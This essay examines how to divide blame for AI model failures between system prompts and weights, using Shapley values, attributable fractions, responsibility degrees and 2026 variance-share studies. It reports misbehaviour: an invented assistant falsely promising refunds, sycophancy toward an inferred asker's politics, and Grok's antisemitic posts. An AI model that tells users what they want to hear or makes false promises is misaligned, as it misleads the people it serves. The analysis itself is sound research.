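Even after everyone has agreed on the alternatives, interaction can prevent a division. Imagine a company that tries two models and two system prompts in a customer-service assistant. The plain prompt asks for accurate answers. The pressing prompt adds that no customer may leave dissatisfied. A run fails if the model promises a refund that the company doesn't offer. These failure rates are invented:

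| | Plain prompt | Pressing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 1% | 2% |
| **Model B** | 3% | 60% |

The company chose model B and the pressing prompt, and a customer has received a promise of a refund. If the alternatives are the plain prompt and model A, changing only the prompt lowers the failure rate by 57 percentage points, from 60 to 3 per cent. Changing only the weights lowers it by 58 points, from 60 to 2 per cent. These reductions add up to 115 points, but changing both the prompt and the weights lowers the rate by only 59 points, from 60 to 1 per cent.

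We can see where the extra points come from by starting at model A with the plain prompt. The pressing prompt by itself adds 1 point, and model B's weights by themselves add 2. Both together add 59. That leaves an interaction of 56 points, which neither produces alone:

60 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 56

The 57 points for the prompt and the 58 points for the weights both include these 56. Anyone who wants shares that add up to 59 has to decide how to allocate them between the prompt and the weights.

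People often divide the blame without noticing, by the order in which they describe the changes. Suppose the company began with model A and the plain prompt, then rewrote the prompt, then switched to model B. The new prompt raised the failure rate by 1 point and the new weights raised it by 58. If the company had switched models first, it would have ended up with the same product and the same failure rate, but the weights would have raised the rate by 2 points and the prompt by 57.

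Accounts of chatbot failures tend to put the weights first, because training comes before prompting. People also go by the order of events when they credit a light switch, which changed last, and forget the bulb, as Rothman and Greenland (2005) point out in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that advertisers commonly credit a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked, even though an earlier one may have made the customer more likely to respond to it. The instructions that xAI added to Grok's prompt were the last thing to change before the worst posts. That is a good reason to examine them first, but not to attribute the whole interaction between prompt and weights to them.

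### Why Shapley's rule gives 29 and 30

The Shapley value averages over all possible orders, so nobody has to choose one. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide what the players in a game win together. Two causes have only two orders, so the prompt gets the average of 1 and 57, which is 29, and the weights get the average of 58 and 2, which is 30. These shares add up to 59, as they should, and it would be easy to report them as a finding that the prompt and the weights mattered about equally.

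But 29 is 1 + 28, and 30 is 2 + 28. Each cause has received its separate effect plus half of the interaction. The halving follows from four axioms, which *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) sets out:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole change.
- **Missingness:** a factor that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two factors that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
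- **Linearity:** if a game is the sum of simpler games, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in those games.

To see how the axioms work, we can split the 59 points into three imaginary games. In the prompt game, the pressing prompt adds 1 point and the weights never add anything, so by missingness and efficiency the prompt gets the point. In the weights game, model B's weights get 2 points for the same reason. In the joint game, the prompt and the weights each add 56 points if the other is present and nothing otherwise, so they are interchangeable and symmetry requires 28 points for each. By linearity, we can add up the three results. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms.

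The equal split comes from the symmetry axiom, so no experiment on the two models could have changed it to 40 and 16. If the interaction had been 5 points or 90, the weights' share would still have been exactly 1 point larger, because 2 − 1 = 1.

The 29 would be a useful figure for a company that sends half of its traffic to model A and half to model B. The pressing prompt raises that company's overall failure rate by 29 points, from 2 to 31 per cent. With two factors, the Shapley value of one is its average effect when the other takes each of its two values equally often. The company in the example used only model B, for which the prompt raised the failure rate by 57 points.

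Players who share winnings might accept the axioms as fair terms, but it is less obvious that the axioms have to hold for causes. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), on how far each fact in a database is responsible for the answer to a query, warns against carrying Shapley's uniqueness proof over to responsibility and argues that there is no single valid measure of it. But *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defends linearity as a kind of consistency. Under certain conditions, if we widen the outcome that agents have to answer for, their responsibility should not shrink. That seems reasonable, but giving up linearity isn't absurd either. Economists have defined a proportional version of the value, which divides joint gains in proportion to what each player achieves alone. The prompt alone adds 1 point and the weights alone add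 2, so the prompt would get a third of the 56 joint points and the weights two-thirds, for totals of about 20 and 39. One extra failure in a hundred runs would make the weights look twice as important as the prompt.

The result also depends on how many causes we count. xAI blamed three passages in Grok's prompt. Suppose a post needed all three passages as well as Grok's weights. If we count the prompt as one cause, Shapley's rule gives half to the prompt and half to the weights. If we count each passage separately, there are four causes, and the weights get a quarter. Now suppose any one of the passages would have been enough, together with the weights. With the prompt as one cause, the weights again get half. With three separate passages, they get three-quarters, because if we add the four causes in a random order, the weights complete the failure unless they come first. Nobody has a neutral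 way to divide a prompt into causes, and we could also count the weights separately, as billions of numbers.

### Points, ratios and odds

The interaction of 56 is in percentage points, and Hogben's flies have already shown that an interaction can shrink on another scale. With these two invented models, it vanishes:

| | Plain prompt | Pressing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Model C** | 1% | 9.2% |
| **Model D** | 9.2% | 50.3% |

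In percentage points, the interaction is 50.3 − 9.2 − 9.2 + 1, or about 33. The odds of failure, which are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing, are about 0.01 at a failure rate of 1 per cent, 0.1 at 9.2 per cent and 1 at 50.3 per cent. The pressing prompt multiplies the odds by ten in both models, and switching from C to D multiplies them by ten under both prompts. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, each change adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the other factor is, so there is no interaction on this scale. Statisticians often use log-odds for rates because the scale has no floor or ceiling.

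Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, recall a 1980 argument for using plain differences in risk when making decisions, because the consequences of a decision depend on the number of cases. The argument applies to the refund company, which has to deal with the false promises its customers receive. A tenfold rise in the odds can mean 8 more false promises per hundred customers or 41 more.

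Models A and B interact in both percentage points and log-odds. The pressing prompt roughly doubles model A's odds of failing and multiplies model B's by about 48. Model B fails in 60 per cent of runs under the pressing prompt. Without interaction, it would fail in 4 per cent if effects were added in percentage points, or about 6 per cent if they were added in log-odds. Another scale could remove the interaction, because the pressing prompt makes both models worse and model B is worse under both prompts. But that scale would have to treat the step from 3 to 60 per cent as no bigger than the step from 1 to 2, and it is hard to think of a legitimate use for it. The Shapley shares also change slightly with the scale. The prompt's share is 49 per cent and the weights' share is 51 per cent in percentage points, compared with 46 and 54 per cent in log-odds.

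Using a scale on which the factors don't interact doesn't divide a single event into shares either. The cannonball's distance is a product, so its logarithm is the sum of a term for speed and a term for angle, but the distance itself still doesn't divide into metres from the powder and metres from the angle.

### Percentages that add up to more than 100

Epidemiologists use a model, proposed by Kenneth Rothman in 1976, that accepts the double counting. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. Rothman and Greenland, who give a short account of the model, draw a sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices. A person falls ill when a pie is complete, and removing any slice of that pie would have prevented or at least delayed the illness. Different pies can produce the same disease.

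They apply this to hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 person-years, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, they would have had 3 cases instead of 12, so 75 per cent of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had not drunk, they would have had 4, so 67 per cent are attributable to alcohol. The total of 142 per cent is correct, because some cases needed both smoking and drinking and count under both.

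By the same method, 57 (95 per cent) of model B's 60 failures per hundred runs are attributable to the pressing prompt and 58 (97 per cent) to the weights. Each percentage is the proportion of failures that would disappear if the company replaced that one thing with the stated alternative. Calculating it requires a choice of alternative, but no rule for dividing the interaction. We can't subtract either percentage from 100 to find how much is left for the other cause, because attributable percentages have no upper limit when added together. Rothman and Greenland describe an argument from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40 per cent of cancer to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and wrongly objected that far less than 40 per cent was left. It would be the same mistake to argue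 that because the prompt explains 95 per cent of the refund promises, the weights explain at most 5 per cent.

*RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can justify decisions made under rules, reports both kinds of figure. A model may give the right decision but go wrong in more than one layer of its justification, such as its use of the rule and its use of evidence. The "involvement" figures are counts of what went wrong, so the benchmark counts such a response once under each layer, and the percentages can add up to more than 100. For "attribution", it counts half under each layer, a convention much like Shapley's that makes the percentages add up to 100.

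Rothman and Greenland also give an example that applies well to model testing. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks, or lower legs, if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the colour in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the colour comes from diet. Similarly, a laboratory that runs twenty models on one prompt could blame a refund promise on the weights, while a deployer who tries twenty prompts on one model could blame the same promise on the prompt.

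How strong a cause seems depends, like a variance share, on how common the other causes it acts with are. If every company used model A, the pressing prompt would look almost harmless. It also depends on what the investigator knows. *Causal models in epidemiology* (Vineis and Kriebel, 2006) illustrates this with a Mr Smith, who leaves the gas on half the time. His fire alarm fails 1 per cent of the time, and his house burns if both happen. Fires from all other causes have a probability of 1 in 1,000. An investigator who doesn't know about the gas or the alarm would put the risk from this combination at 5 times the background risk. If he knew that the gas was on, he would put it at 10 times, and if he also knew that the alarm was broken, at 1,000 times. An investigator who has read the prompt but doesn't know which model was running is like the one who knows only that the gas is on, and will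 probably underestimate what the prompt did.

They also caution that the usual formulas for these percentages miss cases that would have happened later without the exposure. A prompt might likewise only make a failure happen sooner. Under the plain prompt, model B might make the same false promise in the tenth reply instead of the second, and a tester who checked only whether a conversation ever contained one would find no effect.

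### Degrees of responsibility

Sometimes no single change would have prevented an outcome. For such cases, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. If someone wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

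A but-for cause always has degree 1. If the customer's refund promise would not have appeared with the plain prompt, and would not have appeared with model A, the prompt and the weights both have degree 1. If either would have been enough without the other, each has degree 1/2, because we would have to remove one before the other mattered. The degree measures how much backup a cause had. It doesn't rank two causes that were both necessary, and degrees aren't shares, since six voters can each have a degree of 1.

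The number also depends on which facts the investigator includes. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match. The fire may need both if the wood is wet, but either is enough if it is dry, so the investigator has to know about the wood. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If the only variables are the two throws, Suzy and Billy are both causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If we add variables for which rock hits, Billy is no longer a cause and Suzy's degree rises to 1. It falls back to 1/2 if we rule out the possibility of Billy, who throws perfectly, missing.

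Halpern accepts that there may be no "right" model of a situation and thinks people should argue about which model represents it better. This is sensible, but it favors whoever chooses the variables. As he points out, if a model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking caused a case of lung cancer. Similarly, if an incident report lists each line of a system prompt but leaves out the weights, nobody can use it to conclude that the weights caused the failure, however carefully its writers tested each line.

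Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. They define blame as the degree of responsibility someone should have expected, given what they knew before acting. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, that marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0. If each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. So a company could have a low degree of blame for choosing model B if it had no reason to suspect the model's weakness, even though the choice was a but-for cause of the false promise.

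### Sorting failures by what they needed

Luo and colleagues come closest to giving shares of one event that has already happened. Their main example is a worker who smoked, was around asbestos and developed lung cancer. They ask which of the two exposures the cancer needed, assign shares for each possible answer, and average the shares according to how probable the answers are. Applied to model B's 60 failures per hundred runs under the pressing prompt, their method gives:

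| What the failure needed | Failures out of 60 | Prompt's share of each | Weights' share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both the pressing prompt and B's weights** | 56 to 57 | 50% | 50% |
| **Only the pressing prompt** | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0 |
| **Only B's weights** | 1 to 2 | 0 | 100% |
| **Either one** | 0 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| **Neither** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The counts are ranges because different mixtures can produce the same four failure rates. Pearce and Greenland show this with two people. If one falls ill after either exposure and the other only after both, each exposure alone makes one person ill, and the two together make both people ill. The rates for the separate exposures add up to the rate for both, even though one person needed both exposures to fall ill. The rates would be the same if one person were sensitive only to the first exposure and the other only to the second.

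In Luo and colleagues' method, this uncertainty cancels out of the final shares, which are 48.3 per cent for the prompt, 50 per cent for the weights and 1.7 per cent for the background. The prompt and weights shares are the same Shapley values as before, 29 and 30, divided by the 60 failures, and the background share is the one failure that would have happened anyway.

The calculation requires an absence of confounding, which means that nothing else that affects failure varies with the choice of prompt or model. A tester can ensure this by assigning prompts and models at random, but it may not hold in a company's own logs. If staff used the pressing prompt mainly for angry customers, for example, the customers' anger might explain some of the failures. Luo and colleagues also assume that neither factor affects the other, and that the effects are monotonic, which here means that neither the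 pressing prompt nor model B's weights ever prevents a failure that would otherwise have happened. Monotonicity is plausible for asbestos but far less so for instructions, which can cause some bad replies and prevent others, much as xAI's updates moved Grok's political answers in both directions.

Whether a particular run of model B would have failed with model A may depend partly on a programming choice, even though the failure rates do not. A patient has only one life, so nobody can observe the other three outcomes, whereas a tester can rerun model A with the same random numbers that model B used. But the two models assign different probabilities to the tokens, and programmers can write the sampling software in more than one way, so the same random numbers can lead to different replies.

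The equal shares for failures that needed both causes are another assumption, which Luo and colleagues call the active-only rule. They also try other rules, and two of these can be applied to the refund example:

| Rule | Prompt | Weights | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Active-only** | 48.3% | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| **Balanced, which gives more to background conditions** | 29.5% | 30.2% | 40.3% |
| **Workplace-oriented, with the weights in place of asbestos** | 38.5 to 38.7% | 59.8 to 60.0% | 1.5% |

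The workplace-oriented rule is for cases in which someone judges negligent exposure to asbestos to be worse than smoking. It gives asbestos 60 per cent of any cancer that needed both causes, so the shares depend on a judgement about conduct made before the calculation. With the same cancer rates from a Norwegian study, asbestos gets 46 per cent under the active-only rule and at least 56 per cent under the workplace-oriented one, while a smoking-oriented rule gives smoking more than 61 per cent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the choice of rule to people who know the field in question. Researchers also differ on which way to adjust the shares. Luo and colleagues' balanced rule gives each cause more when either would have been enough than when both were needed, whereas Chockler and Halpern's formula does the opposite.

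We can find the minimum number of failures that needed both causes without assuming monotonicity or any rule for sharing. At most 2 of the 60 could also have happened with model A under the pressing prompt, because model A fails only twice in a hundred runs there. At most 3 could also have happened with model B under the plain prompt. So at least 55 needed both. If the customer's false promise is a typical failure, the chance that it needed both the pressing prompt and model B's weights is at least 55 in 60, or about 92 per cent.

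## What do experiments find when they divide variation between prompts and models?

The refund assistant's failure rates were made up, but in 2026 several groups filled in the same kind of table with results from real models. They ran many models on many prompts and calculated how much of the variation in the results was associated with the prompt and how much with the model. Most measured political opinions or exam performance, which are easier to score than misbehaviour. Of two groups that used political questionnaires, one attributed about nine-tenths of the variation to the prompt and the other attributed about nine-tenths to the model.

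### Twelve political personas

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, a questionnaire of 70 political statements. For each statement a model had to choose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In most runs the system prompt first told the model what sort of person it was. There were twelve of these personas: an economic left-winger, an economic right-winger, a social libertarian and a social authoritarian, each in a moderate, a stronger and an extreme version. The extreme left-winger, for instance, regards all wealth as theft. A thirteenth condition had no persona. With ten runs of every combination the models gave 63,700 answers, and the researchers scored each completed questionnaire from 0 to 100 on several axes. These are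 the shares for the two axes they concentrate on:

| | Persona | Model | Interaction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic axis (market to left)** | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| **Society axis (tradition to progress)** | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

The interaction is three to seven times as large as the model's main effect. The models differed little in their average position and more in how they responded to a given persona. For example, five of the seven gave less left-wing economic answers when playing the extreme left-winger than when playing the milder version, while Claude and DeepSeek did not.

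Bućan and colleagues concede that the persona's large share is partly true by construction, since they wrote the personas to cover the whole political range. They argue that the model's small share is not, because a model with rigid safeguards would have kept the same political position under every persona, which would have raised the model's share. This seems only partly right. If one model's position had stayed fixed while the other six shifted with the persona, most of the extra variance would have gone to the interaction between model and persona, because the fixed model would have been to the left of the others under some personas and to the right under others.

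The shares also have to add up to 100 per cent, so a larger share for the persona means a smaller one for the model. Suppose the personas had moved every model only a tenth as far. Variance is proportional to the square of distance, so the variance from the persona and from the interaction would fall to a hundredth of its value. If the average differences between models and the random noise stayed the same, the model's share on the economic axis would rise from 2.5 to 56 per cent, and the persona's would fall from 88 to 20. This rough calculation shows that the model's small share, like the persona's large one, depends on the personas being extreme.

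Extreme personas may also make models more alike. The researchers measured how far each persona moved each answer, then correlated these shifts between models. The average correlation was 0.34 to 0.46 for the moderate personas and 0.66 to 0.81 for the extreme ones. The extreme authoritarian persona lowered the models' average score for liberty from about 56 to about 6 out of 100, which is so close to the bottom of the scale that models have little room to differ.

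### Ten ways to ask for an opinion

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models on three political questionnaires, but used a separate set of seven models to compare the effects of model and prompt. They used no personas. They kept the questionnaire statements identical and changed only a short phrase in front of them, using ten phrases that included "What is your opinion on the following proposition:" and "Share with me your opinion on the following proposition:". Bućan and colleagues describe the experiment more broadly, as one that varied the wording of the questionnaire.

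Unsurprisingly, the phrase made little difference. On the five axes in the main results, the model accounted for 90 to 98 per cent of the variance and the phrase for less than 2 per cent. An appendix gives somewhat different figures for the same experiment, and on one further axis, attitudes to authority, the model's share is only 73 per cent. Each model answered each version once, so nobody can separate the interaction between model and phrase from random noise. Either could explain the remaining variance on the authority axis, which is about a quarter of the total.

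The choice of models matters here as well. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, one of the questionnaires, six of the seven models scored between −6.3 and −2.5, on the left, while Grok scored +3.0. From the averages that Sakhawat and colleagues list, we can calculate that leaving out Grok would cut the variance between models by about four-fifths. The model's share would fall only from 99 to 96 per cent, because the ten phrases produced so little variance. The finding therefore doesn't depend on Grok, but the percentage is a poor measure of how much the models differ.

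In the same paper, when the 26 models each answered one identical prompt ten times, the model accounted for 90 per cent of the variance on this economic axis. When the seven models answered ten different prompts, it accounted for 97 per cent. The share was higher because the seven models were further apart than the 26; varying the prompt cannot have raised it.

### Why both can be right

The two groups used different samples of prompts, and variance shares depend on the sample, so a tester could get both results from the same models. Sakhawat and colleagues' result is relevant to a company that wants to know whether harmless rewording will alter its chatbot's politics. Bućan and colleagues' result is relevant if the company wants to know whether a customer who controls the system prompt could make the chatbot authoritarian.

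Bućan and colleagues come close to showing this with a small control experiment. They gave DeepSeek a 228-word persona with no political content, about as long as the extreme political ones. It moved the model's answers by about 4 points on average, while four extreme political personas moved them by about 38. They ran this control on only one model, but the result suggests that the extreme personas moved the answers because of their content rather than their length.

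A single sentence can be enough. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put one line in front of survey questions: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without that line, six models gave answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of 500 items that divide the parties. With it, the figure was between 14 and 43 per cent. A line in which the asker claimed to be a university researcher changed it by 5 points at most. Here are the scores they give for four of the models on the Political Compass, from −2 on the left to +2 on the right:

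| | No introduction | "As a conservative Republican..." |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | −1.31 | +0.50 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | −1.26 | +0.73 |
| **GPT-4o** | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| **GPT-5** | −1.07 | +0.47 |

For these eight numbers, the added sentence takes 83 per cent of the variance, the model 7 and the interaction 10. The norms of reaction even cross, since GPT-4o starts slightly to the right of Gemini and DeepSeek and ends well to the left of both. (The gaps in the first column are small enough that chance might explain them.)

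Törnberg and Schimmel also found that leaving out the introduction does not give a neutral starting point. They asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time, not far below the 87 per cent for someone who claimed to be a progressive Democrat. A model's account of its reasons is weak evidence of how it works, but this result is a reason for caution when measuring a prompt's effect against "no prompt".

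Experiments differ on whether persona or wording matters more. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) varied both in 13 small open models. They gave the models five personas from a public dataset and a personality test of 44 statements. They then paraphrased the persona, the instruction and the statements, and relabelled the answers, for example from 1–5 to A–E. For many statements, these supposedly meaningless changes explained more of the variation than the persona did, including in models with 14 billion weights. Persona had mattered much more than wording in Bućan and colleagues' experiment, but they wrote their personas to produce different answers to the very questions they asked. Schwager and colleagues suspect that their own personas may have included too little about personality. They also acknowledge that the size of the effect depends on which rewordings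 they chose, and that interactions among the parts of the prompt left much of the variation unexplained.

### One prefix, two directions

In these political studies, the interaction is fairly small compared with the larger main effect, but it can be much bigger. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, looked for it in a test with no task, so that no model could do well or badly. The program starts with two random tokens, adds the token the model rates most probable, drops the oldest one and repeats. Sometimes the model ends up producing a single token forever, which is called a fixed point. The score is the fraction of 96 random starts that end this way.

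Vera Zúñiga then put the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents in front of the text at every step:

| | Without the prefix | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| **Falcon3-1B** | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| **Minerva-3B** | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| **Pythia-410M** | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| **Qwen1.5-1.8B** | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| **SmolLM-1.7B** | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct** | 0.57 | 0.01 |

The prefix moved every model by at least 0.4, two of them up and four down. An analysis of variance on these twelve numbers attributes 2 per cent of the variation to the prefix, 26 per cent to the model and 72 per cent to their interaction. The prefix's share is small because the increases and decreases nearly cancel out, much as they did for the invented plants in three soils. The direction of a model's change can also depend on the prefix. A second prefix from the same document raised Qwen1.5-1.8B to 0.98 and left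 SmolLM at zero.

Vera Zúñiga looked for a general rule behind these effects, and proposed and withdrew five in turn. The first was that prose and markup (text full of formatting symbols) have different effects, in a direction that depends on the model. Another was that prefixes always lower the score, which held in all 18 tests on two models but failed when she added seven more models. The others were that no text raises the scores of two models, that only certain models' scores can move both up and down, and that the scores of models trained to follow instructions are hard to raise. The last rule failed because one of twelve texts, the opening lines of a C program, raised one such model's score from 0.71 to 0.92.

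These results are very narrow in scope. The models are tiny by current standards, with between 0.4 billion and 3 billion weights, and Vera Zúñiga chose the six in the table because their measurements could go either up or down. Random pairs of tokens are nothing like a conversation, and with a context of sixteen tokens instead of two, four of the six models had no fixed points left to measure. The 72 per cent therefore can't be used to estimate how large the interaction is in a chatbot. The five failed rules are more useful, because each had looked sound on a small sample of models and texts, and many claims about prompts rest on samples no larger.

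### Questions, languages and chance

A third source of variation is the question itself, since some questions are harder than others. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, took standard exams for language models and altered the questions in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos, blank lines or quotation marks, or paraphrasing them. For each model they then divided the variance in right and wrong answers into two parts:

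V(total) = V(between questions) + V(between versions of the same question)

For example, a model might answer 100 questions in ten versions each and get 10 per cent of the answers wrong. At that failure rate, all the variance is between questions if the model fails the same ten questions in every version, but between versions if it fails every question in exactly one version.

Romanou and colleagues found that differences in prompt wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models they tested, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper limits because each model answered each version of a prompt only once, so any randomness between runs counts as an effect of wording.

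Different changes hurt different models. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two of the models lost to the most harmful change of each type, on average over six exams:

| | Word-level changes, such as typos | Padding, such as quotation marks | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, with minimal reasoning** | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Llama and GPT-5 appear equally fragile when tested only with typos. Llama looks fragile and GPT-5 robust when the test uses only padding, but paraphrases alone make GPT-5 look fragile and Llama robust. Among the six open models, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63 per cent of cases.

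Two studies of MMLU, one of these exams, also reached opposite results. Romanou and colleagues report that more than half of the variance on MMLU came from the versions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) assigns 80 per cent to the questions and their subject categories, 10.5 per cent to the interaction between question and model, 6.7 per cent to the model and only 2.7 per cent to everything involving the prompt. But Messing used four ordinary prompts, without typos or padding, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across them. Another difference is that Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in single answers, whereas Messing divides the uncertainty in an average score, and averaging reduces some kinds of variation more than others.

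The same choice makes a large difference in a study of languages. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination, a model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten that were meant to be neutral, and the researchers measured where the neutral ones fell between the two sides. They report that language explains about five times as much of the systematic variation as the model does. That is correct, but the systematic variation is only 12 per cent of the total:

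| | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation between passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Language, including how it varies by topic** | 62% | 7.5% |
| **Topic** | 26% | 3% |
| **Model, including its interactions** | 12% | 1.4% |
| **Differences within one combination** | not counted | 88% |

The 88 per cent comes from the ten prompts within each combination. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute it to the prompts rather than to random sampling, because it was the same when they made the models always pick the most probable token. Some of these prompts ask for a different kind of text or a different aspect of the topic, so they differ in more than wording, unlike Sakhawat and colleagues' ten paraphrases. The 88 per cent also applies to single passages, such as the one reply a user reads. If an auditor compares averages of ten passages instead, the variance from the prompts falls to a tenth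 and their share drops to 42 per cent.

The researchers used a single set of translations, so they can't tell whether a model responded to Greek or to these particular Greek phrases. But language does seem to matter on other tests too. *Clash of Languages* used passages that models wrote freely, while *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses political tests and reports that language, the phrasing of instructions and the answer format each add variation to most models' scores.

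### Unsafe replies

There is much less evidence about misbehaviour. Messing also analysed replies to 36 requests from AILuminate, a safety test that covers subjects such as hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Four models answered the requests, which gave 141 usable replies, and three other models judged whether each reply was safe. The variance shares come from the uncertainty in the overall safety rating:

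| | Share |
|---|---|
| **Which model was the judge** | 43.8% |
| **Differences between the replies** | 20.8% |
| **Interaction between reply and judge** | 16.7% |
| **Interaction between the judge's instructions and the judge** | 12.4% |

Nearly three-quarters of the uncertainty therefore involves the judge. The prompt in this analysis is the judge's prompt, and the table doesn't separate the weights of the models under test from the requests they received. Both contribute to the 20.8 per cent, because each item combines one request with one model's reply. The judges agreed that most replies were safe, and the variation came mainly from about 6 per cent of the replies, or eight or nine. That is a very small basis for any general claim. The analysis does show that two investigators with different judges may disagree on how many failures there were, even before they try to divide the blame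 between prompt and weights.

If the shift that Törnberg and Schimmel measured is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, then it is another kind of misbehaviour. Their study is good evidence that one sentence can produce the shift and that its size differs between models. But the evidence consists of multiple-choice answers about politics from six models, and the researchers did not calculate how much of the variance came from prompts and how much from models. The 83 per cent figure above is for four models under two prompts.

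There are two reasons to doubt that the political results can stand in for misbehaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compares 11 models' self-descriptions with their behaviour in four tasks. Across separate conversations, the self-descriptions matched behaviour on implicit bias, which training shapes, but not on sycophancy, which depends heavily on the immediate context. Sakhawat and colleagues found no significant relationship between their 26 models' political scores and the models' mistakes in labelling the political slant of news articles. So neither 88 per cent for the prompt nor 90 per cent for the model is a reasonable estimate for something like Grok's antisemitic posts.

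### What to report with a percentage

These studies disagree less than their percentages suggest, which would be easier to see if researchers reported each percentage with its conditions. Bućan and colleagues' headline result, for example, concerns whole-questionnaire scores on a 0-to-100 economic scale, from seven commercial models in May 2026 and thirteen equally weighted system prompts, twelve of them political personas. The persona accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in those scores, the model for 2.5 per cent and the interaction for 8.4 per cent. Changing any of those conditions can change the percentages.

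The share of variation attributed to the persona depends on how often each prompt is used. In that experiment, one-thirteenth of the runs had no persona. In a product whose users almost never ask for a political persona, nearly all runs would have none, and the persona's share would be much smaller.

The choice of scale matters most when scores are close to its ends. The extreme personas pushed scores there, so the differences between models could look larger in log-odds, which stretch the ends. Researchers who study rare failures will have the same problem, because most of their rates will be close to zero.

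Researchers can estimate the interaction between prompts and models only if they run some combinations more than once or have another measure of the noise. They should also say whether they list the interaction separately, as Bućan and colleagues do, or count the model's interactions in the model's share, as Amayuelas and colleagues do. Bućan and colleagues have published all the raw answers from their seven models, so anyone can recalculate those models' shares with a different weighting.

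## Do prompts and weights act through a common measure inside the model?

Sober did allow one way to divide Jane's height. Suppose people grew by collecting what he called "height particles", some from their genes and some from their environment. If Jane had received, say, 100 particles from her genes and 80 from her environment, and each particle made her a centimetre taller, her genes would have contributed 100 of her 180 cm. We could work this out by counting the particles, without imagining a different childhood for her.

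A language model is a calculation, and anyone who has the weights can inspect every number in it. One of those numbers might be a common measure of what the prompt and the weights contribute. For that, both would have to add to it, the amount from each couldn't depend on the other, and the total would have to determine how the model behaves.

### Measuring a trait

A model turns each token it reads into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each of its layers adds something to that vector. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the running total builds up until the model uses it to predict the next token. The numbers in the vector, called activations, change with the context, unlike the weights. Researchers have found that some directions in the space of activations correspond to recognisable features of the text, and that the vector's position along such a direction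 reflects how strongly the feature is present.

Some of these directions correspond to character traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sets out the usual recipe, which it takes partly from the work of Chen and colleagues (2025) on "persona vectors". A researcher tells a model to display a trait, such as sycophancy, then tells it to do the opposite, and compares its activations over the two sets of responses:

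v = mean activation (responses with the trait) − mean activation (responses without it)

Chen and colleagues found that prompts and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples) both shift activations along persona vectors, and that the model shows more of the corresponding trait when the shift is larger. These vectors are therefore the most obvious candidate for a common measure.

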